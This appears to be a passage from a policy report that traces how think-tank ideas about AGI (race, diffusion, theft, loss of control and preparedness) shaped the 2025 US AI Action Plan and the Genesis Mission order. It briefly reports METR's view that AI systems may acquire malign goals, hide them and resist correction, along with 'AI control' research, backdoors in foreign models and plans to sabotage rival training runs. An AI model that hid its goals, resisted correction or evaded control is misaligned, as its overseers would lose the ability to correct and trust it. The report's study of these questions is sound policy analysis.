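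The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made its comparison after the Action Plan came out in July. It looked at the replies of 755 organisations, which equals the total minus IFP's 9,313 individuals. It separated the plan's actions into those that matched common requests, such as AI education and data centres, and those that seemed to come from the administration itself, such as the campaign against "woke AI". It doesn't explain how it coded the replies or how often a request had to recur to count as a trend.

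None of the three projects used AGI as a category, so they can't show whether think tanks promoted the idea to the White House. The institutes' own texts are better evidence, starting with those that use the term freely.

### RAND's five problems

RAND's clearest statement was *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a short February 2025 paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. They define AGI as AI with human-level or even superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They call its emergence plausible but give no date, saying the timing is uncertain.

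The first problem Mitre and Predd raise is that AGI might suddenly give its owner a decisive military advantage through "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back. This is the race framing, although they treat it as a possibility and don't build a whole strategy on it.

The second problem is a systemic shift in power. Even without a single decisive weapon, AGI might change what makes countries strong, through their economies, armed forces and institutions. A country that developed AGI second could still gain more from it by adopting it better. This is the diffusion framing, which implies nearly the opposite priorities from the first problem.

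Third, AGI might guide non-experts through making a weapon of mass destruction. Officials were already familiar with this danger because Executive Order 14110 had included it in a legal definition in 2023.

Fourth, AGI might act autonomously enough to be considered an independent actor. It could pursue aims that nobody gave it, or people could hand it so many decisions that they are no longer in control. Mitre and Predd therefore include loss of control in a list for national security officials, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

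The fifth problem is instability. Even if nobody builds AGI, a government that believes its rival is about to do so might panic, miscalculate or attack first.

The list is useful mainly because it shows that addressing one problem can make another worse. A crash programme might reduce the risk that a rival gets a wonder weapon first, but it would probably worsen the fifth problem. Tight restrictions on models keep dangerous help away from amateurs, but they may also slow the adoption that is central to the second problem. An official who accepted everything in the paper would still not know what to do until somebody decided which problem came first.

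RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of "Day After AGI" games about how the US government should respond to AGI. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what each meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting through the government's normal procedures. This is good evidence that the definition matters in practice, since different agencies would have responded to an order to "prepare for AGI" in different ways.

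### SCSP's memo to the president

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) was much less cautious. Its January 2025 memo proposing programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project used "AGI" throughout without defining it. A footnote referred readers to "Levels of AGI", a paper led by Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, which grades AI by the share of skilled adults it can match or outperform. On that scale, the chatbots of 2023 already counted as "emerging" AGI.

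SCSP told the president to expect the "next level" of AGI in 2025. On the DeepMind scale, this would be a system at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. That is a bold forecast, but weaker than what many readers would understand by "AGI this year".

The footnote for the date cites Sam Altman's essay "Reflections" and an article by SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari. Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. He gave no year for AGI itself. SCSP's claim about when AGI would arrive therefore rested partly on statements from a company with a commercial interest in AI, and went somewhat further than those statements.

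SCSP offered more evidence on China than the congressional commission did. It named two Beijing institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, as national programmes that openly aim at AGI, and pointed out that the United States had no programme with that name. Luong's later caution about translating the Chinese term for AGI also applies here.

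The memo also presents AGI as the successor to electrification and digitisation, and discusses infrastructure at length, including China's electricity generation, which was about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022, roughly twice the American figure. The country that spreads a technology like electricity most widely gains the most from it, which fits awkwardly with a plan to acquire AGI through a few urgent national projects.

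SCSP wanted several of those projects at once, on the grounds that AGI isn't purely a matter of hardware and so more than one attempt is affordable. The proposals included:

- a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, under a general who would answer to the president's AI adviser
- a six-month steering committee like the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose members drove the development of radar and the atomic bomb
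- a national infrastructure bank to lend to large AGI projects and invest in them
- a set of options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had weaponised against the United States

SCSP also wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for AGI development, and export controls on source code and training data. The memo uses the arrival, race and theft framings. The dangers it describes are weaponised AGI, theft, espionage and sabotage by rival nations. SCSP didn't raise the possibility that an American AGI might escape its operators' control.

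### A rival proposal: deterrence by sabotage

Two months later, Eric Schmidt, SCSP's chair, co-wrote a very different plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data. They defined superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They objected to a Manhattan Project for AGI because they expected China to respond to it, and they proposed making that response the basis of stability.

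Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state close to building superintelligence endangers everyone else, because it may be able to dominate them if it succeeds and would harm them if it lost control of the system. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and they have the means, because training needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. Their options range from spying to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes. Each side knows this, so neither makes an open bid for a monopoly. The three call this condition "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

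Deterrence is one of three parts of the paper's strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models so that terrorists can't use them. The third is competitiveness, which includes making more chips in the United States. Unlike SCSP's memo, the paper treats loss of control as a serious risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors are especially worried about AI that does AI research, because it could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise.

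The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection. A government can tell when somebody has launched a missile at it, but it will struggle to tell whether a rival's data centre is running an ordinary commercial model or the last training run before superintelligence. Better algorithms can matter as much as hardware, and they don't show up on satellite images. A state could therefore act too late for deterrence to work, or attack a cloud provider by mistake. An advocate could reply that sabotage only has to cause delay, and that spies learn a lot about large projects. But the scheme still depends on both sides agreeing roughly what would trigger sabotage, and nobody had defined that.

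In its January memo, SCSP had also asked for ways to attack AGI systems, but only those an enemy had turned against the United States. The March paper treats sabotage as likely before anyone has finished building an AGI system.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of Hendrycks's centre, replied to OSTP in much more conventional language. Its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* urged the country to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". This is consistent with the paper, which has a part on competitiveness, but an official who saw only that sentence would not have guessed that one of the group's leading figures had just warned against a dash for superintelligence.

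### How the institutes wrote to the White House

IFP (2025) never used "AGI" in its 14-page submission and gave no date for any capability. Its closest reference to AGI was a mention of a $1 million prize for the first open-source model with human-level abstract reasoning.

IFP's main argument about danger was an economic one about theft. AI companies race against each other, so a company that pays for protection against China's best state hackers falls behind the ones that don't. Each company therefore spends too little on security, though the country would be better off if all of them spent more. To fix this, IFP proposed that the government create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts with federal help on permits and financing. In return, the companies would have to accept strict security requirements.

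IFP also asked the Defense Department to build a pilot data centre to "Security Level 4", a standard from RAND's work on protecting model weights. A data centre at this level could withstand routine attacks by the most capable hackers, and IFP said no AI training centre had reached it. IFP credited RAND for the standard. Through such borrowing, RAND's ideas could reach a federal drafter by way of IFP.

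IFP treated control as an engineering problem. It called for a research effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It listed the benefits as "more precise control", better detection of hidden backdoors and new scientific insights. Readers who know the AGI literature will recognise the concern about loss of control in what others will take as a proposal for reliable software. IFP called such projects "moonshots", the word SCSP had used for programmes to acquire AGI.

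The change of tone at CNAS is visible in the work of Caleb Withers. His October 2024 commentary backed its call for preparation with a forecast of vastly larger models by 2030. He was also one of eight contributors to the CNAS reply, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025). Its summary calls on the government to strengthen its capacity to "understand and engage with emerging AI opportunities and risks". This is much the same advice, but the summary omits the forecast that made it urgent. The summary also covers security at laboratories, promotion of American AI abroad and talks with China about AI security.

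The language may be quieter partly because some people at CNAS disliked the term "AGI". The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary that CNAS republished on July 30, dismisses it as "an arbitrary term" without a clear definition. However, CNAS republished it after the Action Plan came out, and one commentary doesn't establish what eight authors thought in March.

CSET's wording changed between 2022 and 2025. Its *RFI Response* (2022) answered a White House request about the national plan for AI research. The first of its 15 recommendations was to "adopt caution when pursuing long-term AI research" that could lead to "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. By 2025, the summary of CSET's advice no longer included this warning. CSET now recommended more federal money for AI research, closer monitoring of technology transfers to China, a system for reporting AI incidents,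 and better science for testing advanced models.

The comparison is imperfect because the two requests were about different kinds of plan. Only the plan for research invited comments about which research to avoid, since the other was a plan for dominance. General-purpose AI had also become an ordinary commercial product in the meantime, so advising caution about creating it in 2025 would have sounded odd.

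Institutes on the right started from markets and national strength. *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, opens by attributing American leadership in AI to the country's existing strengths and describes it as "not by accident". R Street Institute (2025), which promotes free markets, replied through its cybersecurity team. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, framed the plan most clearly in terms of diffusion. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, quotes its proposal to make rapid adoption across the whole economy the "cornerstone" of the plan.

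The table sets these texts beside the two company submissions discussed below.

| Text | Uses "AGI"? | Definition and date | Framings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, five problems, February 2025 | Yes | Human-level or better at a wide variety of cognitive tasks; no date | Race, diffusion and loss of control, each as a possibility; preparedness |
| Special Competitive Studies Project, memo, January 2025 | Yes | Refers to a scale of levels; "next level" in 2025 | Arrival, race, theft |
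| IFP, submission | No | None | Theft, preparedness; loss of control in engineering terms |
| CNAS (Chilukuri and colleagues), summary of submission | No | None | Theft, preparedness, diffusion |
| CSET, summary of submission | No | None | Preparedness; theft, as technology transfer |
| Foundation for American Innovation, opening of submission | No | None | None; ordinary leadership |
| OpenAI, opening of submission | Yes | No definition; the industry "approaches" it | Arrival, race |
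| Anthropic, submission | "Powerful AI" instead | Matches or exceeds Nobel laureates in most disciplines; as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Arrival, theft, preparedness |

### What the laboratories wrote

OpenAI opened its proposals to OSTP by saying that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and faces a determined rival in the Chinese Communist Party. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, since it then asked for protection from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material, which it called a matter of national security.

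Anthropic avoided the term "AGI" but described the technology more specifically. It expected "powerful AI", its phrase for a system with the intellectual ability of a Nobel laureate in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to help laboratories protect their models. According to Carvão and colleagues, Anthropic warned that the theft of one frontier model could undo the whole system of export controls. This warning about theft was stronger than IFP's, and it came from a company that would have had to carry out the extra security itself.

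The most alarming language came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff wrote in *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) that AI was getting better at AI research "in a feedback loop that could be very destabilizing". They thought that AI systems would plausibly acquire malign goals, hide them and resist correction. These are the automated-research and loss-of-control framings, barely softened. Yet METR's first two requests were for better security at the leading laboratories and standards on measuring dangerous capabilities. Both could have come from IFP or CNAS, and an official could grant them without believing any of METR's reasons.

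Other groups described fast progress without naming an endpoint. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, told OSTP that the capabilities developed during Trump's term would be "even greater" than those of the past several years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) includes "prepare to adapt as the technology evolves" as one of its three themes, an uncontroversial version of the preparedness framing.

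Many of the practical proposals came from more than one organisation. IFP asked for special zones for data centres, and Just Security reported that CNAS and OpenAI did too. CNAS, CSET and the Center for Data Innovation all wanted a national database of AI incidents. This overlap makes later claims of success hard to assess. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) wrote in *Winning the AI Race* that the Action Plan "aligns closely" with its recommendations, including its own reply to OSTP. CSET found that the plan contained many recommendations from the more than 10,000 respondents. Both may well be right, but dozens of other organisations could have claimed the same agreement.

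## The July 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025, a little over four months after the deadline for public comments. The plan has 30 objectives under three "pillars" (innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security) and about a hundred recommended actions. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

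The plan refers to advanced AI as "frontier AI", "the most powerful AI systems" and "increasingly powerful general-purpose models". It does not use the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". The office that drafted it must have known them, since OpenAI had opened its reply to that office by saying that American industry was approaching AGI.

### A race for the largest ecosystem

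In the introduction, the three officials state that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. They write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here includes chips, models and applications, and presumably the companies and countries that build on them. Its size is a matter of degree and a country can lose its lead within a few years, so winning this race would not be permanent.

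The officials also compare the contest to the space race, which had a finish line. A quotation from Trump on the opening page comes closer to the race framing. He says that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power" and that the country needs "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Those lines would fit in SCSP's memo on AGI, but Trump was talking about several technologies, with AI as his example, and he named no threshold.

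After the introduction, the plan uses the phrase "AI race" only once, in its objective on the electricity grid. AGORA's plain-text copy omits the introduction, so a search of that copy finds very little about a race. In the launch announcement (White House, 2025), Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and said that the world should continue to run on American technology. He was describing a contest for customers and standards. The plan does not describe a race to AGI.

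One objective, "Advance the Science of AI", could be read as allowing for AGI. The Action Plan calls large language models a "paradigm shift" and says that future breakthroughs "may similarly transform what is possible with AI". The aim is for the United States to remain the leading pioneer of such breakthroughs. The Biden administration's NSM-25 extrapolated from growing inputs such as data and computing power, whereas this passage emphasises new ideas, which are harder to forecast. The objective's only recommended action is to prioritise investment in research on new paradigms.

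### Slow adoption as the bottleneck

The diffusion framing is much easier to find. Under "Enable AI Adoption", the AI Action Plan says the bottleneck is "not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications" but "the limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations. It gives health care as an example and attributes the slow adoption to distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

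If a hospital needs three years to approve a diagnostic tool, a better model released in the meantime does little for its patients. Government therefore gains more by speeding up approval and agreeing on standards than by helping laboratories build the next model. The AI Action Plan recommends "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test AI tools quickly with a regulator's support, and national standards for particular industries. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks.

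The AI Action Plan calls for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to compare how widely the security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. Under the race framing, the first question would have been how close each country was to AGI. The plan's foreign policy pillar also emphasizes adoption. It calls for exporting the whole American "technology stack", from chips to standards, and argues that the "distribution and diffusion of American technology" will stop rivals from making US allies dependent on them.

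The AI Action Plan makes a similar argument about science. It says AI will help researchers form hypotheses, but warns that AI's predictions are "of little use if scientists cannot also increase the scale of experimentation". This is nearly the opposite of the automated-research framing, in which AI does the work of researchers and progress accelerates. Both claims can be true, since most experiments in AI research run on computers and don't need a laboratory. But the plan doesn't discuss AI that does AI research, so that framing is also absent.

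An advocate of urgent preparation for AGI would object that slow adoption is specific to today's tools. A hospital has to reorganise its work around a program that reads scans, but a system that could do an employee's whole job might need much less reorganisation, and might do the reorganising itself. The argument about bottlenecks is therefore strongest if AI improves gradually, and the AI Action Plan doesn't say what the government would do if AI improved suddenly.

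Many people had made the case for adoption before July 2025. The Center for Data Innovation had asked the White House to make it the "cornerstone" of the plan, Jake Sullivan had argued for it in his speech on NSM-25, and RAND had listed it as the second of its five problems. The plan clearly uses the diffusion framing, but no single institute is the obvious source, so the grade is "parallel".

### Dean Ball's account of the drafting

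Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* is the fullest account of how the plan came about. It is an interview with Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where he was a senior policy adviser. Ball came to the White House in April 2025 from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, and joined the Foundation for American Innovation after leaving. The interviewer, Santi Ruiz, works at IFP and is a friend of Ball's.

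Ball said that OSTP "held the pen" and that he held it personally for most of the process. In Washington, the person with the pen receives comments from other offices and decides what to do when those comments conflict. By late April, the draft was about 75 percent similar to the final text. Ball spent the next two and a half months working with the agencies on the wording and persuading their leaders to support the plan.

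The public comments were due on March 15, which left the drafters only about six weeks to use them before most of the text was in place. Ball found some of the comments "extremely useful", especially specific ones about power for data centres. Others introduced him to perspectives he would never have considered, such as those of dairy farmers, although the plan did not end up with the section on agriculture that he wanted. But he said that he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House, and that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas.

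An institute looking for its influence in the plan might therefore do better to search Ball's earlier reading than the submissions to OSTP. It could also search Ball's own earlier writing, such as his November 2024 roadmap for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. If a passage he wrote before joining the government matched one in the plan, it would be graded "traced", because he would have written both. That would be a think-tank researcher's influence on policy through a government job instead of a submission.

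Agencies normally comment on a whole draft strategy before it is approved, but Ball sent each one only the objectives that concerned it, partly because he feared leaks and delay. He described the result as 20 to 40 small negotiations in parallel. Only White House offices saw the full text early, about a month before publication. Ball also used AI to simulate agencies' objections before they arrived.

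A general forecast about AGI would have been awkward in such a document. It would naturally have gone in the introduction, but no agency was responsible for that section, and Sacks was one of its three signatories. A concern from debates about AGI could more easily enter the plan as an action for a named agency, under a heading that didn't mention AGI.

### What Sacks and Krishnan thought of imminent AGI

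Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, both came from venture capital and publicly doubted that AGI was near. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong, because they assumed a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all the others behind. He argued that several companies were competing and that the best models performed about equally well.

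Krishnan went further after the release of GPT-5, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had effectively proved it wrong. One model's launch is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, since GPT-5 might have disappointed for reasons that had little to do with the long-term trend. Similar performance among leading companies also doesn't show that AGI is far away, because several companies could approach it at the same time.

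Both men posted these comments after the plan was published, so the posts don't prove what they believed while Ball was drafting it, though it would be surprising if they had completely changed their minds in a few weeks. In his statement at the launch, Sacks mentioned the need to put American workers at the centre and to avoid "Orwellian uses of AI", neither of which is a concern about systems escaping their operators.

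Ball, the plan's principal drafter, was closer to the AGI literature. In the Statecraft interview he said that much of what AI "doomers" care about comes down to values, alignment and "maintaining human control", and that Republicans were well prepared to think about such questions. He therefore took the subject of control seriously, while at least one of the officials who signed the plan rejected the usual argument for why control would soon be urgent. Ball doesn't say that anyone removed the term AGI from a draft, but he and the signatories could all accept a text that avoided it.

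### Concerns that entered under other names

The clearest example of think-tank language in the AI Action Plan is its objective on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan says that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. The plan calls for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to lead a research programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", the last of which means resistance to inputs designed to fool a model.

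"Control" can mean two things here. In engineering, a control system keeps a machine on course, as an autopilot does. In AI safety research, "AI control" means methods that prevent a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. The AI Action Plan doesn't specify which meaning applies, and its explanation mentions only unpredictability.

The closest think-tank text is IFP's submission, which argued that unreliability was limiting the military use of AI, because it is hard to tell how current systems reach decisions and they behave unexpectedly in new settings. IFP suggested coordinating interpretability research through defence agencies. The Action Plan gives the same reason and proposes a similar arrangement. OSTP received the submission about six weeks before the draft was settled, and Ball discussed IFP's proposals in detail in the interview. The similarity could have other explanations,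 since DARPA had already run a programme on explainable AI and Anthropic was also promoting interpretability. But neither matches both the argument and the arrangement as well as IFP's submission does, so the grade is "probable". The grade applies only to the engineering version of the loss-of-control framing, because the Action Plan never suggests that an American system might resist its operators.

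The AI Action Plan does cover hostile behaviour by AI systems made in other countries. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is to check adversaries' systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden weakness planted on purpose, so the plan traces a system's malicious behaviour to the intentions of its maker.

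The plan oddly places monitoring of rivals under its objective on adoption. The intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and several other bodies are to gather and share intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". This applies the preparedness framing to other countries, and "projects" is broad enough to cover a private laboratory or a state crash programme. But the Senate roadmap of May 2024 had already called for continued monitoring of adversaries' AI, including AGI, and NSM-25 had ordered a review of intelligence priorities. Officials didn't need a think tank to suggest the monitoring, so the grade is "parallel". Ball called it one of the hardest items in the plan to carry out, and said he had barely worked with the intelligence agencies.

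The preparedness framing is most explicit in the passage on jobs, under which a new research hub at the Labor Department is to "conduct scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels". RAND and others had recommended planning for several AGI outcomes without choosing one, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had urged OSTP to prepare to adapt. Their concerns were mostly about security, though, and the exercise in the plan covers only the labour market. Anthropic's request for better Census Bureau data on the economic effects of AI is at least as close to the surrounding text, since the drafters also want to use Census data on companies' adoption of AI. The grade is again "parallel".

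The plan's best new argument is for testing AI models. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, ending developers' duty to report on their largest models, and the White House says in the plan that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". But it still wants CAISI to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers. It argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". An official who dislikes regulating American companies can accept this argument, because the tests help the country anticipate what its adversaries will be able to do.

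IFP had asked for government capacity to evaluate "US and adversary models", and the Action Plan calls for assessments of "U.S. and adversary AI systems". This report grades the similarity "parallel" because the government's own earlier policy is the likelier source. The AI Safety Institute was already testing American models under NSM-25, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 had given the government a reason to examine Chinese models too.

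The AI Action Plan keeps two of NSM-25's four subjects for testing, cyber operations and biological and chemical weapons, and adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It doesn't mention the two subjects closest to the AGI literature, models that act maliciously on their own and models that automate the creation of other dangerous models. The plan's list begins with "such as", so CAISI could still have tested for autonomy. NSM-25 was also still in force at the time.

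The last of these borrowings is the plan's call for the Commerce Department and others to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips, to ensure that the chips are not in "countries of concern". One way would be to time signals between a chip and servers at known locations, which would show roughly how far away the chip was. In January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on security features that could help enforce export controls. Fist later moved to IFP, whose submission mentions hardware that could support "chip tracking for export controls".

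The idea of location verification probably reached the drafters from think tanks, because chipmakers had little reason to promote it. It is less clear which think tank was responsible, and members of Congress were also interested. Ball said the recommendation meant literally that location verification was worth exploring, and that he wasn't technical enough to judge whether it would create a security weakness. The proposal doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven framings, but it is closest to theft, because both concern a rival obtaining American technology that the United States meant to withhold.

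| Passage in the plan | Closest earlier text | Framing and grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption" | Center for Data Innovation, March 2025: adoption as the "cornerstone" | Diffusion: parallel |
| Frontier systems are "poorly understood"; DARPA should lead research on interpretability and control | IFP, March 2025: interpretability research through defence agencies | Loss of control, in engineering terms only: probable |
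| Intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" | Senate roadmap, May 2024: monitoring of adversaries' AI, including AGI | Preparedness: parallel; officials likelier than think tanks |
| Scenario planning for "a range of potential AI impact levels" | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, March 2025: prepare to adapt | Preparedness, for jobs only: parallel |
| Risks in American models are a "preview" of what adversaries will have | NSM-25, October 2024: testing of frontier models; IFP, March 2025: evaluation of US and adversary models | Preparedness: parallel; NSM-25 likelier |
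| Location verification for advanced chips | CNAS, January 2024: security features on chips; IFP, March 2025: chip tracking | Closest to theft: parallel; think tanks likelier than companies |
| Data centres that resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" | RAND (2024): security levels for model weights; IFP, March 2025: a pilot secure data centre | Theft: parallel |
| None | None | Arrival, race, automated research: absent |

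### The data centres: one case in full

The data-centre row initially seems to be the best evidence of RAND's influence. In the plan, the White House says that data centres for military and intelligence use "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the best-known study of how to protect advanced AI from such attackers.

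Sella Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts for the paper (31 according to its conclusion), including 14 current staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting outdated software to a "military takeover" of the building. They also sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each class has a security level, defined as the protection that would probably stop attackers in that class.

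Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hackers. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states make a top priority. At that level, a company would protect its model weights with eight independent layers of security and keep them on a completely isolated network except when using them to serve customers. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach Level 5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

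In the chapter on security levels, Nevo and his co-authors write that off-the-shelf products cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against "a determined and capable state actor". The longest phrase the two sentences share is "determined and capable". That phrase and the nearby "state actor" would together score about 62 points under the method researchers applied to the Affordable Care Act, far below their threshold.

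A three-word match is also easy to find elsewhere. In March 2025, IFP said that protecting "the data centers that house these systems" should be a national priority. Its sentence and the White House's both contain "the data centers" and, later, "must be". IFP also wrote of defending against "nation-state-level actors". The wording therefore gives no reason to prefer RAND to IFP as the source.

The two documents are also about protecting different things. RAND wanted AI companies to stop thieves from copying their models. The White House wants to secure data centres that the government itself uses, and its stated reason is that AI will process some of the government's most sensitive data. Ball confirmed in the interview that the recommendation covers facilities under contract to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department and doesn't regulate private ones. The plan comes closest to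 RAND's subject in a separate passage on helping American developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders, but that passage sets no level of security.

RAND's report came out early enough to have influenced the plan. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and announced the final one in its newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), on May 30, 2024, nearly a year before Ball's draft took shape. The evidence that RAND had contact with the plan's drafters is weaker. The report thanks Anne Neuberger and Chris Inglis, who had both held senior cybersecurity posts under Biden, but nobody known to have worked on the plan. RAND's standards did reach OSTP indirectly, because IFP cited them when it asked the Defense Department for a pilot data centre at Level 4.

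The plan says the new standards for secure data centres are to involve, "as appropriate, relevant Federally Funded Research and Development Centers". This points towards RAND, which runs several of these centres, but other organisations run them too. One is MITRE, which also sent OSTP a submission, according to Just Security. RAND used MITRE's catalogues of hacking techniques in its own report.

The government's own practice explains the sentence at least as well. Agencies have long had rules for computers that hold secrets, and RAND partly borrowed from the government, since its Level 5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most highly classified information. Ball had heard complaints that the official standards were out of date and that some private data centres might be more secure than classified ones, which would be reason enough to ask for new standards.

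The grade for both RAND and IFP is "parallel", although IFP is the likelier source because it asked for a secure data centre and had a documented route to OSTP. RAND probably did more than anyone to make security against states a normal subject in AI policy, but that isn't enough to attribute this sentence to it. The grade would change if a draft of the plan were found to contain "Security Level 5".

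Ball considered and declined IFP's more ambitious proposal, Special Compute Zones for private companies. He told Statecraft that he understood why Fist wanted to attach security conditions to the use of federal land, and that cybersecurity guarantees were "a real thing", but he worried that a future government could write whatever it liked into the lease. The plan opens federal land to data centres without requiring companies to defend their models against nation states. A smaller version of the idea appeared that September, when the Energy Department invited proposals for data centres at the Idaho National Laboratory and asked for a security plan with each.

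### A gap, or a sound choice

Ball had expected attacks from every direction, and the plan's good reception surprised him. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which had asked for preparation and adaptability, praised it. In the reactions that IAPS published, Joe O'Brien welcomed the provisions on AI incidents and connected them with the institute's earlier call for a "nervous system" in government for AI threats. Another comment singled out the emphasis on secure and reliable defence systems. People who worried about advanced AI could find much of what they wanted in the plan, although it did not use the term "AGI".

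The plan's omission of AGI can still look like a gap. The plan doesn't estimate how quickly AI might improve or identify developments that should lead agencies to change course. If a laboratory automated most of its research next year, officials would find recommendations on chips, exports and electricity, but none on supervising that laboratory or slowing it down. The plan also doesn't specify who would be in charge if an American AI system escaped control, because its section on incidents is about keeping critical services running when AI systems fail.

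The best defence of the omission is that the plan's goals were meant for "near-term execution", as its three signatories put it. Ball said he wanted actions that agencies could take immediately with their existing budgets and legal powers. An agency can't do much with a forecast of AGI, particularly when experts disagree about what the term means. A chapter on what to do in 2028 would also have had few readers in the White House, where, according to Ball, the chief of staff's horizon is about ten days.

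Many of the actions are also useful whether or not AGI arrives soon, including those on electricity, chips, secure data centres and better tests. For longer-term questions, the Action Plan points to a separate national plan for AI research, which is to give priority to new paradigms and to work on interpretability and control. When NITRD asked the public for ideas for the research plan, it set a horizon of three to five years.

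This is a good reason to leave out the word "AGI", and perhaps the date as well, but a weaker reason to leave out national security planning for a range of outcomes. The plan assigns the Labor Department that kind of planning for jobs, in a single sentence that requires no definition of AGI and no agreement about when it will come. The plan could have included a similar instruction for the Defense Department or the National Security Council, and Sacks could have signed it without changing his views.

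## From the Genesis Mission to the June 2026 national security memorandum

In November 2025, four months after the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which compares a federal AI programme to the Manhattan Project. The congressional commission on China had made the same comparison a year earlier, when it called for a race to AGI. But the order does not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence", and the programme's goal is to speed up scientific research.

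### A Manhattan Project for science

Trump put the Energy Department in charge of a shared computing platform that would combine the department's supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets and AI models trained for particular fields. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, would use it to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The energy secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the mission's aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

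The Genesis order has little in common with what the commission had asked for. It contains neither the multiyear contracts nor the priority rating for AI suppliers, and much of the work depends on whatever money Congress has already made available. The Special Competitive Studies Project had wanted a general in charge of the computing cluster it proposed, but Trump chose the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories.

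That choice also gave officials their own reason to think of the Manhattan Project, because the Energy Department and its laboratories grew out of that project, as Trump points out in the order. The order does not mention a race to AGI. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration also compared the mission to the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project analogy is therefore "parallel" at best as evidence of borrowing from the commission or a think tank.

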